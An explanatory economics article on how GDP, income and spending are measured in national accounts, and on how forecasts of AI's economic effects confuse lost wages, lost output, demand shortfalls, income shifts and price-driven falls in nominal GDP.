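# Income, output, demand and distribution in forecasts of AI's economic disruption

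## How national accounts record output, income and spending

Governments use national accounts to measure what a country produces, who earns the income from that production and what they spend it on. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will disrupt the economy take most of their terms from these accounts. These forecasts usually make one or more of four claims: that workers will lose income, that the economy will produce less, that spending will fall short of what the economy could produce, or that income will move from one group to another, most often from workers to the owners of firms. Forecasters often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the rest, although each can be true while the other three are false.

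An illustrator who loses commissions loses income, but if nurses' pay rises by the same amount, total output and the division between wages and profits stay the same. Output can fall because a large generation retires, even if nobody is displaced, there is no shortage of customers, and wages and profits keep their shares of income. Spending can fall short of capacity even in a growing economy. If capacity grows by 5 percent in a year and spending by 3 percent, output rises and everyone's income may rise too, but some of the new capacity stands idle. Income can also shift toward owners even when every worker gets a raise, if profits grow faster than wages.

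Most countries compile their accounts under common rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The sixth and latest edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition and adds rules for newer parts of the economy, including digital products. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles the US accounts. Santiago Calderón (2026), in the BEA working paper *Toward Economics Statistics On*, notes that the US accounts still follow the 2008 edition and that the United Nations has given countries a target window of 2029–2030 to adopt the 2025 edition.

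The US accounts began as a response to the Great Depression. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) describes how the Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income, and the first figures went to the Senate in 1934. A monthly series followed in 1938 and was immediately useful because it showed that incomes had fallen 11 percent between August 1937 and March 1938, a drop that annual figures could not track.

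### Three measures of one total

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of final goods and services produced within a country in a given period. "Final" means the buyer is the end user. Flour that a baker turns into bread is an intermediate input, a good or service that a producer uses up to make something else.

Suppose an economy has an output of 1,000 a year (the unit could be billions of dollars). Suppliers sell parts and business services worth 400 to other firms, which make finished products and sell them for 1,000. For simplicity, the suppliers buy nothing from anyone else.

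| | Suppliers | Makers of finished products | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Intermediate inputs | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Value added | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| of which wages | 250 | 350 | 600 |
| of which profits | 150 | 250 | 400 |

The production measure of GDP is the sum of each producer's value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other producers to make it. Adding up sales instead would give 1,400, because the suppliers' 400 would count once in their own sales and again in the price of the finished products. BEA estimates that US firms and governments had a gross output, which includes this double counting, of $29.2 trillion in 2012, compared with a GDP of $16.3 trillion.

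The income measure adds up what people and firms earn from production, which in this example is 600 in wages and 400 in profits. Wages include benefits, as employee compensation does in the US accounts, and "profits" stands for everything else. BEA divides this remainder into taxes on production and imports (less subsidies), the operating surplus of businesses, and an allowance for the wear and aging of capital. It calls the sum of compensation and these items gross domestic income (GDI).

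The spending measure adds up purchases by final users. In the example, households consume 700, businesses invest 200 and the government buys 100. Exports equal imports, so trade adds nothing to the total. Investment here covers new buildings, equipment, software and research, plus any change in inventories. Buying shares does not count, because it only changes who owns an existing claim.

Statisticians subtract imports in the spending measure of GDP because the other categories already include them. When a company buys imported servers costing 10 for a data center, investment and imports both rise by 10, and GDP does not change. The subtraction only removes foreign production from the total, so it does not mean that imports reduce domestic output.

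Total output, measured as value added, equals total income and total spending by construction. Income matches value added because it includes profit, which is whatever remains after a firm has paid its other costs. Spending matches because the accounts count a rise in inventories as investment, as though the firm had bought its own unsold goods.

Workers in the example spend 0.9 of their income on consumption, and owners spend 0.4. Workers therefore consume 540 out of 600 and owners 160 out of 400, which adds up to total consumption of 700. Each group spends the same share of any extra income, so 0.9 and 0.4 are also their marginal propensities to consume (MPC), the part of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. The example leaves out taxes.

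### Why the published figures differ

Statistical agencies cannot see every transaction, so they estimate spending and income from different surveys, tax records and company reports. The two totals therefore never quite match. BEA calls the difference between total spending (GDP) and total income (GDI) the statistical discrepancy. It generally considers the spending data more reliable, but it also publishes the average of the two measures because several studies found that the average tracks growth better than either alone.

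The statistical discrepancy was about $245 billion in 2023 and $192 billion in 2024, according to the June 2025 edition of *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. In 2022 it was $76 billion, with the opposite sign. Each amount is below 1 percent of GDP, but so are many estimates of AI's effect on output so far. A claimed AI effect of half a percent of GDP in 2024 would have been smaller than that year's gap between two official measures of the same thing.

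Real GDP and real GDI can still grow at similar rates. In the third quarter of 2026, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent and real GDI at 4.4 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Revisions created more uncertainty that quarter than the gap between the two measures, since BEA's first estimate of GDP growth had been 3.4 percent.

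### Real, net and national

Nominal output is output valued at current prices. Real output removes the effect of price changes, and economists calculate it by dividing nominal output by a price index called a deflator. Suppose the example economy makes the same goods next year but every price falls by 10 percent. Nominal GDP falls to 900 and the deflator falls from 1 to 0.9, so real GDP is still 1,000 (900 divided by 0.9). When a product improves, BEA counts the improvement as an increase in quantity, not price. Its chained indexes update the weight of each good as spending patterns change. In the third quarter of 2026, nominal GDP grew at a 6.2 percent annual rate, and rising prices account for the difference between that and the real growth rate.

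GDP is "gross" because it does not deduct depreciation, the loss of value as capital wears out or becomes obsolete. If 120 of the 200 invested in the example replaces old equipment, net domestic product is 880. The gap between gross and net widens as an economy moves toward assets that age quickly, such as software and computers. Under the 2025 SNA, net domestic product will also deduct the depletion of natural resources, according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), the body of international agencies that oversees the standard.

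GDP measures production within a country. Gross national income (GNI) measures what the country's residents earn, so it adds the income they receive from abroad to GDP and subtracts income paid to foreigners. BEA illustrates the difference with a Japanese company's car plant in the United States. All of the plant's value added counts toward US GDP, but the part that goes to its Japanese owners is not US national income. If foreigners owned firms earning 50 of the 400 in profits in the example economy, GDP would still be 1,000 but GNI would be 950. A country with highly productive AI companies can therefore keep only part of the income they generate.

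### What GDP leaves out

Many things that make people richer or poorer are not production, and GDP does not include them.

A transfer, such as an unemployment benefit, is a payment for which the recipient supplies nothing in return. BEA includes transfers in personal income but not in GDP. If a government replaced a displaced worker's whole wage with a benefit, it would restore the worker's income without directly adding to output. The worker's spending might still lead to more production.

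BEA also excludes capital gains, because a change in the price of an existing asset creates no new goods. If the shares of the example's firms gained 300 in value, their owners would be 300 wealthier, but GDP would still be 1,000. Personal income does include dividends. An AI boom that enriches shareholders mainly through higher share prices can therefore have little effect on the income accounts, at least until shareholders spend the gains.

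BEA, like the SNA, also leaves out unpaid household work, such as housework, do-it-yourself projects and the care of family members. It does so partly because this work has little effect on the rest of the economy and partly because including it would make the accounts less useful for studying business cycles. When a laid-off parent looks after a child who used to attend a day-care center, GDP no longer includes the center's fee, although the child still receives care. Housing is the main exception among the things people provide for themselves. BEA estimates the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes and includes it in GDP, so GDP does not change when a tenant buys the house.

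Free digital services raise a similar difficulty. Riley (2025), in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, points out that household consumption excludes search engines and social media, though experiments show that users value them. Riley cites preliminary British research that valued the digital leisure services households produce for themselves at 8 percent of nominal GDP. Estimates for AI tools alone are much smaller so far. Shehab (2026), in *GDP and the Limits of Macroeconomic Measurement*, reports estimates that generative AI gives its users tens of billions of dollars a year in benefits beyond what they pay. That is small relative to US GDP of about $30 trillion, but it could grow. Measured consumption also falls when someone uses a free chatbot to get the same service they would once have paid an adviser for.

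### Saving, investment and plans that fail

The spending and income measures together yield a rule about saving that recurs in arguments over whether automation can starve an economy of demand. Write Y for GDP, C for consumption, I for private investment, G for government purchases, X for exports and M for imports. The spending measure is then

Y = C + I + G + (X − M).

Setting aside income from abroad, households and firms can do three things with what they earn. They consume it, pay it in taxes (T, after subtracting any transfers they receive) or save it (S), and profits that a firm retains count as saving:

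Y = C + S + T.

Both right-hand sides equal Y. Setting them equal and cancelling C gives

S = I + (G − T) + (X − M).

Private saving equals private investment plus the government deficit plus the trade surplus. The trade surplus is included because a country that sells more abroad than it buys acquires claims on foreigners, and those claims are a form of saving. In the example, workers save 60 and owners save 240, for a total of 300. Investment is 200. The government collects no taxes, so it borrows the 100 it spends, and trade is in balance.

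This equation always holds for recorded amounts, so it cannot show that an economy is healthy. The amounts people plan to spend and save need not satisfy it. Suppose firms have produced 1,000 as usual, but worried households spend only 650, leaving goods worth 50 unsold. Statisticians record the unsold stock as inventory investment, so investment is 250, saving is 350, and the two sides still match (350 = 250 + 100). GDP for the period is still 1,000, although 50 of the investment was unplanned.

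Firms respond by producing less, which cuts wages and profits and with them consumption. Assume that wages and profits keep their 60:40 split, that planned investment and government purchases stay at 200 and 100, that interest rates and prices do not adjust, and that households go on spending 50 less than they used to at any given income. Consumption is then 0.7 of output, less 50. Output settles where production equals planned spending:

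Y = 0.7Y − 50 + 300, which gives Y ≈ 833.

Saving in that year is 300, the same as before anyone tried to save more. Economists call this the paradox of thrift. The saving equation held at an output of 1,000, in the year of unsold goods and at an output of 833, so it cannot show that demand is adequate. It describes recorded amounts, which can differ from the amounts people planned. Nor does whatever owners save necessarily drop out of spending. At an output of 1,000 they saved 240, and businesses and the government spent it.

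### Potential output and the output gap

Whether an output of 833 is too low depends on potential output, which is what the economy could produce with its workers and capital normally employed. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, so if potential output in the example is 1,000, the gap is −167. The cause is a demand shortfall, which means that planned spending is too low to buy potential output at current prices and interest rates.

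Economists infer potential output from the size of the labor force, the stock of capital and the trend of productivity, because surveys cannot measure it, and they revise their estimates often. AI makes this inference harder because the estimate depends on how much the new technology lets people produce, which is in dispute.

Forecasts tend to merge a fall in output with an output gap. If a disaster cuts potential output from 1,000 to 900 and the economy produces 900, it has lost output but has no gap, so more spending would only raise prices. If AI instead lifts potential output to 1,100 while planned spending stays at 1,000, output has not fallen, but there is a gap of −100 and perhaps unemployment that extra spending could cure.

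### Where AI and data appear

Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no separate line for AI. But GDP already includes AI production, under software, equipment, computing services and the products that firms make with them.

The 2025 SNA still treats AI as computer software but makes it more visible in the accounts. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note behind the revision, reasoned that AI belongs with computer software because it is essentially a set of programs. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the new standard's chapter on the subject, therefore names the asset class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to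 report AI as a separate item within it. How the accounts record an AI purchase depends on the buyer and the contract.

| Transaction | Entry in the accounts |
|---|---|
| A firm takes a multi-year AI license and bears the risks and rewards of ownership | Investment in software |
| A firm builds an AI system for its own use | Investment in software, usually valued at cost |
| A firm buys a robot or tractor with AI built in | Investment in equipment |
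| A firm pays a regular fee for AI without a long-term contract | Intermediate input |
| A household pays for a chatbot | Consumption |
| A household uses a free chatbot | No consumption |

Investment and consumption are final spending and add to GDP directly, less any imported part. A fee that one firm pays another adds to the supplier's value added and reduces the buyer's, so GDP rises only if the buyer produces more or spends less on other intermediate inputs. Much commercial use of AI is paid for this way, because firms reach the models through cloud computing, which the UN draft describes as mainly an intermediate input. If the data center is in another country, the fee is an import. If a foreign company owns a data center in the home country, the value added counts toward domestic GDP, but the owners' profit is excluded from GNI.

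When a firm builds an AI system for itself, the guidance note excludes the cost of training data from the system's value. Otherwise statisticians would count the data twice, as an asset of its own and as part of the software. The draft chapter makes an exception for data that a firm assembles for a single program and cannot reuse. Some AI systems also improve with use. The draft does not count this learning as investment, because its cost is expected to be small, and suggests that statisticians instead assume a long service life for the system.

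The larger change is to the treatment of data. According to the IMF (International Monetary Fund), the 2008 rules counted the cost of producing data as intermediate consumption, so a firm that paid staff to build up customer records recorded an expense. The 2025 SNA treats data as an investment if the firm will use it in production for more than a year. The people the data describes are not counted as producers. According to the UN draft, they supply no service by clicking to accept a website's terms.

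In the example, suppose that 40 of the 600 in wages goes to employees who build lasting databases for their own firms. The new rule counts those databases as output, so investment rises by 40. Profits also rise by 40, because the firms now have an asset to set against the wages. GDP becomes 1,040, and the labor share, the part of total income paid for work, falls from 60 percent to under 58, even though what people actually earn and produce has not changed.

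Santiago Calderón has estimated the size of this change for the United States. The method multiplies the pay in each occupation by the share of working time spent creating data assets, which ranges from 90 percent for data entry keyers to 10 percent for software developers, and then scales up the result to cover equipment and other costs. The resulting estimate of investment in data is $205 billion in 1997 and $875 billion in 2024. Because this investment was already large at the start of the period, including it raises average annual GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points. It has a greater effect on how that growth is explained. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, which uses the same experimental estimates, finds that including data raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third. Until BEA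 makes the switch, this difference in definitions will affect comparisons of investment or profits between the United States and countries that have already adopted the 2025 rules.

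## Why lost wages are not the same as lost output

When a firm replaces staff with AI, it stops paying their wages, but the work still gets done. Whether GDP falls depends on what the AI costs the economy and on what the displaced workers do next.

### An industry that automates its work

Suppose some suppliers in the example economy are accounting firms. They sell services worth 100 a year to other businesses and pay all of it in wages, so they add 100 to GDP and earn no profit. An AI company then offers to do the same work for 20. The accounting firms lay off their staff, buy the AI service and keep charging clients 100. Clients get the same service at the same price, so nominal and real output move together. Assume too that everything the economy produces is sold, even though owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do.

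The accounting firms now keep 80 as profit. If the AI company runs the service on otherwise idle domestic servers and needs no extra staff, its revenue of 20 is also profit. Wages have therefore fallen by 100 and profits risen by the same amount. Value added in accounting falls from 100 to 80, the AI company adds 20, and GDP stays at 1,000 even if none of the accountants finds other work.

Servers, electricity and engineers usually have other uses. If the AI company takes them from production worth 20, the economy gains the AI service but loses other output of the same value, and GDP is 980. GDP is also 980 if the accounting firms import the service, because the 20 is then a foreign producer's value added. In both cases, wages fall by 100 and profits rise by only 80.

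Now suppose all the accountants find new jobs where they produce and earn as much as before. They add 100 to the output of other industries, and clients still get their accounting.

| Source of the AI service | Displaced accountants | Wages | Profits | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare domestic capacity | Stay idle | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Other production, or imports | Stay idle | 500 | 480 | 980 |
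| Spare domestic capacity | All find equal jobs | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Other production, or imports | All find equal jobs | 600 | 480 | 1,080 |

All four results follow from one rule: output changes by the cost saving minus the value of the labor left idle.

Change in GDP = (value of labor replaced − cost of the AI to the economy) − value of labor left idle

The cost saving in this rule is the whole economy's, which can differ from the 80 that the accounting firms save. If the AI runs on servers that would otherwise be idle, it takes nothing away from other production, so the economy saves the full 100 of labor. If the AI uses resources worth 20 that other production could have used, or is imported for 20, the economy saves 80. With a saving of 80, GDP falls by 20 (80 − 100) if all the accountants stay idle and rises by 30 (80 − 50) if half of them find equivalent jobs.

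With a saving of 80, GDP falls only if more than 80 percent of the accountants' labor goes unused. If the AI service cost 95 instead of 20, the saving would be 5, and GDP would fall if more than 5 percent of their labor went unused. An AI system that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces therefore threatens output more than one that is far cheaper, even if both displace the same number of people.

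The table also shows that a falling labor share does not by itself mean that workers are poorer. If every accountant finds an equal job and the AI service is imported, wages are still 600, but the labor share drops from 60 percent to about 56. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point with growth rates. Labor income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, so a smaller share of a larger total can be worth more. The post assumes that without AI, real GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of it. If AI raised growth to 5 percent, workers as a group would earn as much after ten years as they would have without AI, even if the labor share had fallen to about 45 percent.

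### A fall in output and output forgone

An economy can leave a lot of labor idle without producing less than it did the year before. If the AI runs on spare capacity and the accountants stay idle, GDP is 1,000, the same as last year, but it could have been 1,100 with the accountants at work. If the service is imported, GDP falls by 20 to 980, when it could have been 1,080. In both cases the economy forgoes 100 of output, which equals the value of the idle labor. The size of the cost saving determines whether any of that loss appears as a fall in GDP from last year.

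Forecasters can also compare GDP with the no-AI baseline, the path the economy would have followed without AI. Suppose other industries would have grown by 20 this year in any case, while the accounting firms import their AI and the accountants stay idle. GDP is then 1,000, which is the same as last year, 20 less than the economy would have produced without AI, and 100 less than it could have produced with AI and everyone employed. Three forecasters describing this same economy could report losses of zero, 2 percent and 9 percent.

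Output can be lower than it would have been in another scenario and still grow. Oxford Economics compares two scenarios with similar productivity gains from AI. In the first, world GDP grows by close to 3 percent a year in the 2030s. In the second, displaced workers struggle to move into new roles, unemployment is higher, household demand weakens and growth averages 2.8 percent. The firm's baseline is 2.4 percent. After ten years, world output in the second scenario is about 2 percent below the first but about 4 percent above the baseline.

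Lasting unemployment makes lost output hard to measure. If the accountants stay out of work for years because they lack the skills that employers want, economists may decide that high unemployment has become normal and lower their estimate of potential output. The estimated output gap then closes even though production has not risen.

### What displaced workers lose

The accountants in the example find either an equal job or none. Many people who lose a long-held job find another, but at lower pay.

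Most later research on displaced workers' earnings starts from the estimate in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). The study used Pennsylvania administrative records that linked workers' earnings histories to information about their employers. It compared people who had left a distressed firm after at least six years there with similar workers who had kept their jobs. The displaced workers' long-term losses averaged 25 percent a year. Their earnings began to fall before they left, so a count that starts at the layoff misses part of the loss. The losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local labor market and the worker's former industry.

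A 25 percent fall in workers' pay can reflect lower output or a transfer to their employers. Suppose the accounting firms import their AI and all the accountants find new jobs that pay 75 in total instead of 100. If they earn less because they produce less, GDP is 1,055, which is 25 lower than if they had stayed as productive as before, and nobody receives the missing 25. If they still produce 100 but are paid only 75, GDP is 1,080 and the other 25 goes to their new employers as higher profits.

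Workers who lose their jobs could plausibly earn less in the next one either because they produce less or because they keep less of what they produce. They produce less if much of what they knew was useful only to their old employer, or if they settle for a job that suits them badly. They keep less if their old employer shared more of its revenue with staff or paid extra for long service. Production is also lost while they are between jobs.

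The original research does not settle how much of the loss each explanation accounts for. In the 1992 working paper, Jacobson and colleagues reported substantial losses even among people who found jobs in similar firms. They concluded that displaced workers mostly lose some attribute of the employment relationship that the data did not identify. Society lost production if that attribute was knowledge of how one firm works, but most of the loss was a transfer if it was seniority pay.

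Later research has made it less certain why displaced workers earn less. A 2014 working paper from the Cleveland Fed, *Why do earnings fall with job displacement*, reviews the theories and concludes that the loss of employer-specific skills is not enough to explain the evidence. It also notes a few studies that cast doubt on whether job loss itself causes large, lasting declines in earnings. Workers at a failing firm might have lost some pay even if they had stayed.

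The 25 percent figure may not carry over to AI, because it describes long-serving employees of troubled firms in the 1980s. Workers who lose a job to AI after a year or two have less seniority to lose, so their loss could be smaller. But if AI takes over the same tasks at every accounting firm, a displaced accountant has no similar firm to move to, and the loss could be larger.

Even severe losses for individuals can be small next to GDP. If a million people earning the average US wage of about $68,000 lost a quarter of their pay, their combined loss would be $17 billion a year. Even if every dollar of that were lost production, it would be only about 0.05 percent of GDP, so the harm to these workers would probably not be noticeable in the GDP figures.

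### Errors in adding up the losses

The most common mistake is to add up the wages that workers lose and count the total as lost GDP. In the example, this would put GDP at 900, when the true figure is between 980 and 1,100. The mistake can even turn a forecast gain in GDP into a loss. ProMarket describes a model by Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron in which AI eliminates about 20 million American jobs and raises long-run output by about $2 trillion. At the average wage, those jobs pay almost $1.4 trillion a year. Counting those wages as lost output would give a loss of more than 4 percent of GDP.

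Some forecasts add a lost wage to the lost spending it paid for. Income and spending are two measures of the same total, so when an accountant who earned 100 and spent 90 loses their job, the economy does not lose 190. If the accountant stops eating out and a restaurant serves fewer meals, the restaurant's lost output is a separate loss. But a forecaster who includes that loss must also include the extra spending of whoever now receives the money that used to pay the accountant.

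Forecasters who follow only the workers tend to leave out whoever receives the money saved on wages. When the accounting firms' costs fall by 80, that money goes to their owners as profit or to their clients through lower prices (which also affect how statisticians measure real output). A forecast that includes the lost wages but neither of these gains leaves 80 of income unaccounted for.

### From $160 billion of lost wages to 1 percent of GDP

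In 2026 the Predistribution Initiative, a nonprofit that works with investors to reduce inequality, published a discussion paper titled *Modeling ghost GDP*. The paper estimates the damage to the US economy from AI displacement in four scenarios, with unemployment at 4.4, 10, 15 and 20 percent. The mildest scenario, "Light", has no net job losses, but about 16 million people move into precarious employment such as gig work. Total wages fall by roughly $160 billion and GDP falls by about 1.0 percent.

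The initiative puts consumer spending at $21.4 trillion, or 68 percent of GDP, so GDP is about $31.5 trillion. The lost wages are 0.5 percent of GDP, half as much as a 1 percent fall in GDP, which would be about $315 billion.

Much of the difference already appears in the paper's figure for lost consumption. The paper calculates that a tax raising $90 billion would cover at most 35 percent of the consumption gap in the Light scenario, so the gap is at least $257 billion. People who lose $160 billion would not normally cut their own spending by $257 billion. Either other households are also spending less or some of the same income is counted twice, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

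The larger problem is that nobody in the Light scenario stops working. A loss of $160 billion spread over 16 million people is $10,000 each, or about 15 percent of the average wage. If they do the same work for less pay, their output has not changed and their employers or customers gain what they lose, so the direct effect on GDP is zero. If they earn less only because they get fewer hours, and no machine or other worker fills in for them, the direct effect is at most $160 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP.

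To reach 1 percent, the shift in income has to reduce total spending by a lot. Suppose the whole $160 billion goes to owners, and that workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 40 cents, as in the example economy. Workers then cut their spending by $144 billion and owners increase theirs by $64 billion, so total spending at first falls by $80 billion, or 0.25 percent of GDP. To produce the published result, each dollar of that fall would have to lower output by nearly four dollars, with no offset from lower interest rates or any other response.

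Delilah Rothenberg, the initiative's executive director, explains in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* that the model intentionally leaves out firms' productivity and efficiency gains to isolate the effect of lower labor income. Rothenberg writes that the figures "are not forecasts" and show the value at risk if nothing offsets the lost income. In an interview in the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Pre-Distribution and the AI Economy* (2026), Rothenberg adds that the initiative takes no strong view on whether AI will raise unemployment.

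That is a reasonable way to stress-test a pension fund's exposure to weak consumer demand, but it gives a poor estimate of GDP because GDP includes the gains it leaves out. Yet the ImpactAlpha article states, without repeating the condition, that the shift to precarious work reduces GDP by about 1 percent.

Leaving out the firms' side matters most in the harshest scenario, where unemployment reaches 20 percent and GDP falls by 11.5 percent. Roughly 26 million more people would be out of work, and at the average wage they would lose about $1.8 trillion in pay, or 5.6 percent of GDP. But AI would presumably be doing their former work. If it used up other resources worth 20 percent of their wages, as in the accounting example, then under the rule GDP would fall by about 1.1 percent before any effect on spending. Output forgone would still be 5.6 percent of GDP, because 26 million people who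 could be producing something would be idle.

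## Falling prices and measured real output

So far, the accounting firms in the example still charge clients 100 after replacing their staff. Competition could instead force the price down. Some writers expect this to happen to much skilled work and fear that GDP will shrink because drafting a contract or keeping a firm's books will cost almost nothing. *AI Dark Output*, an essay from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and semiconductors, argues that AI will do a growing amount of useful work at prices so low that GDP will show a decline. One of its examples is the price of a basic will, which fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years and could now fall to $0.50 in a single year.

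### A price that falls by 80 percent

Suppose that households now buy the accounting service themselves, perhaps for their tax returns. They buy 100 units at a price of 1, and all other final purchases come to 900. AI then cuts the cost of a unit to 0.2, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The AI runs on spare capacity, the accountants stay idle, and buyers still take everything the economy produces. If households go on buying 100 units, then

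Nominal GDP = 900 + (100 × 0.2) = 920

Real GDP at the old prices = 900 + (100 × 1) = 1,000.

Nominal GDP falls by 80, or 8 percent, but people receive the same goods and services. Income also falls by 80, because the accountants lose 100 and the AI company earns 20. The same purchases now cost 80 less, so people as a group can still afford them. The accountants are much poorer, while their former customers are better off unless they have large debts, which do not shrink when prices fall.

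A lower price usually attracts more business. Suppose that households buy 200 units.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Units of accounting | 100 | 200 |
| Price per unit | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spending on accounting | 100 | 40 |
| Other spending | 900 | 900 |
| Nominal GDP | 1,000 | 940 |
| Output valued at first-year prices | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Output valued at second-year prices | 920 | 940 |

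Real growth now depends on which year's prices the statistician uses:

- At first-year prices, 1,100 ÷ 1,000 = 1.100, or growth of 10 percent.
- At second-year prices, 940 ÷ 920 = 1.022, or growth of 2.2 percent.

Economists call the first calculation a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index. Neither is wrong. The first values each extra unit at 1, although nobody bought those units until the price fell. The second values them at 0.2, although some buyers would have paid more. The US accounts use the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two:

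√(1.100 × 1.022) = 1.060, or growth of 6.0 percent.

The Fisher price index for the same two years falls by 11.3 percent. Multiplying the real GDP index by this price index gives the change in nominal GDP (1.060 × 0.887 = 0.940), a fall of 6 percent in a year when real GDP rises by 6 percent. A forecast that AI will "shrink GDP" could therefore be right about nominal GDP but wrong about real GDP.

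### When firms buy the service

SemiAnalysis also describes a firm that used to buy a human resources service from a provider for $10,000 and now does the work itself with $10 of AI. The essay concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990. That would be true if the service were a final product, but it is an intermediate input. The provider and its suppliers lose $10,000 of value added. The firm's costs fall by $9,990, so if it keeps its prices the same, its value added rises by $9,990. The AI company's value added rises by $10, so the total change in GDP is zero. If the firm instead passes the saving on through lower prices, nominal GDP falls, but real GDP does not.

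An AI subscription that a firm buys adds to GDP only through what the firm sells. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a finished program for $100. The program adds $100 to GDP, of which $25 is the AI provider's value added and $75 is the software company's. If the tool saves the company labor, the gain goes into its operating surplus, and statisticians cannot separate it from other profit.

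BEA measures each industry's real value added by double deflation, which means deflating the industry's gross output and intermediate inputs separately and then subtracting the inputs from the output. This requires prices because, as the Federal Reserve (2023) points out, nobody can subtract the number of parts a carmaker buys from the number of cars it makes.

In the original example, makers of finished products sold 1,000 and bought inputs of 400, including 100 units of accounting. Suppose an AI company takes over the accounting at 0.2 per unit and the makers don't change their own prices.

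| Value added | Before | After, at current prices | After, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting service | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Other suppliers | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Makers of finished products | 600 | 680 | 600 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At current prices the makers' inputs cost 320, so their value added is 680. At the old prices the same inputs are worth 400, and the makers' real value added is still 600 because they turn the same inputs into the same products.

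If the official price index missed the fall in accounting prices entirely, statisticians would put the accounting industry's real value added at 20 and the makers' at 680. Both figures would be wrong, but measured real GDP would still be 1,000. If households bought the service instead, the same mistake would distort the total. Nominal GDP would be 920, the price index would show no change, and statisticians would report an 8 percent fall in real GDP that never happened. The fear that cheap AI will make output seem to disappear is therefore much better founded for services sold to households than for those sold between firms.

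Double deflation can also give strange results when the price of an input collapses, according to a post from the World Economics Association. Suppose the makers produced output worth 1,000 and used 1,000 units of accounting at 0.2 each. They would spend 200 on accounting and 300 on other inputs, leaving value added of 500. At the old prices, the same inputs would be worth 1,300, so real value added would be −300. Using more recent prices makes such results less likely.

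### Why rapid progress can add little to growth

When the price of accounting fell by 80 percent and households bought twice as much, accounting shrank from 10 percent of spending to 4.3 percent (40 out of 940). Whether a cheaper product gains or loses share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift toward a product when it becomes cheaper relative to others. If this elasticity, σ, is constant and other prices do not change, then

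s₁ / (1 − s₁) = s₀ / (1 − s₀) × (p₁ / p₀)^(1 − σ)

where s₀ and s₁ are the product's shares of spending before and after, and p₀ and p₁ are its prices. Take an elasticity of 0.5 and a 90 percent fall in cost that sellers pass on in full. The last term is then the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. Relative to other goods, people buy about 3.2 times as much of the product but pay a tenth as much per unit. A product that began with 10 percent of spending ends with 3.4 percent, about a third of its former share. With an elasticity of 1 the share would stay at 10 percent, and with an elasticity of 2 it would rise to 53 percent.

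Real GDP growth is roughly the average of each product's growth, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose accounting keeps improving at the same pace, so that each year its price falls by 80 percent and purchases double.

| Year | Price | Units | Share of nominal GDP | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | 200 | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 400 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
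| 4 | 0.008 | 800 | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The technology improves just as fast in the fourth year as in the second, but it adds only a sixth as much to growth.

Multiplying the yearly Fisher indexes, which BEA calls chaining, gives total growth of 9.9 percent over the period. Using first-year prices throughout would give 70 percent, because this method would still value each of the 800 units at 1. BEA used fixed prices of this kind until 1996, and according to its *Estimating Methods* (2023), they tended to overstate growth in the years after the base year.

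The economist William Baumol described the other side of this process in the 1960s. Industries where productivity grows slowly, such as teaching or live music, still have to pay wages that compete with those elsewhere. Their costs therefore rise relative to other industries', and they take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, by contrast, became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy. As these shifts continue, overall economic growth depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

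Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies a similar idea to the tasks within a production process. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. Past computing fits this pattern. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

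Cheap skilled work therefore limits how much AI adds to growth, but does not reduce real output. AI would add more if it also spread to the slow industries, or if demand for cheap expertise were very elastic. Forecasters' task-based models weight AI's cost savings similarly.

The price of AI is itself falling extremely fast. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, to $219 billion. Over a year, the price per token (a fragment of a word) from a model of given ability fell by about 97 percent. But answers became about 2.2 times as long, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94 percent. The real quantity of answers therefore grew about 39-fold a year.

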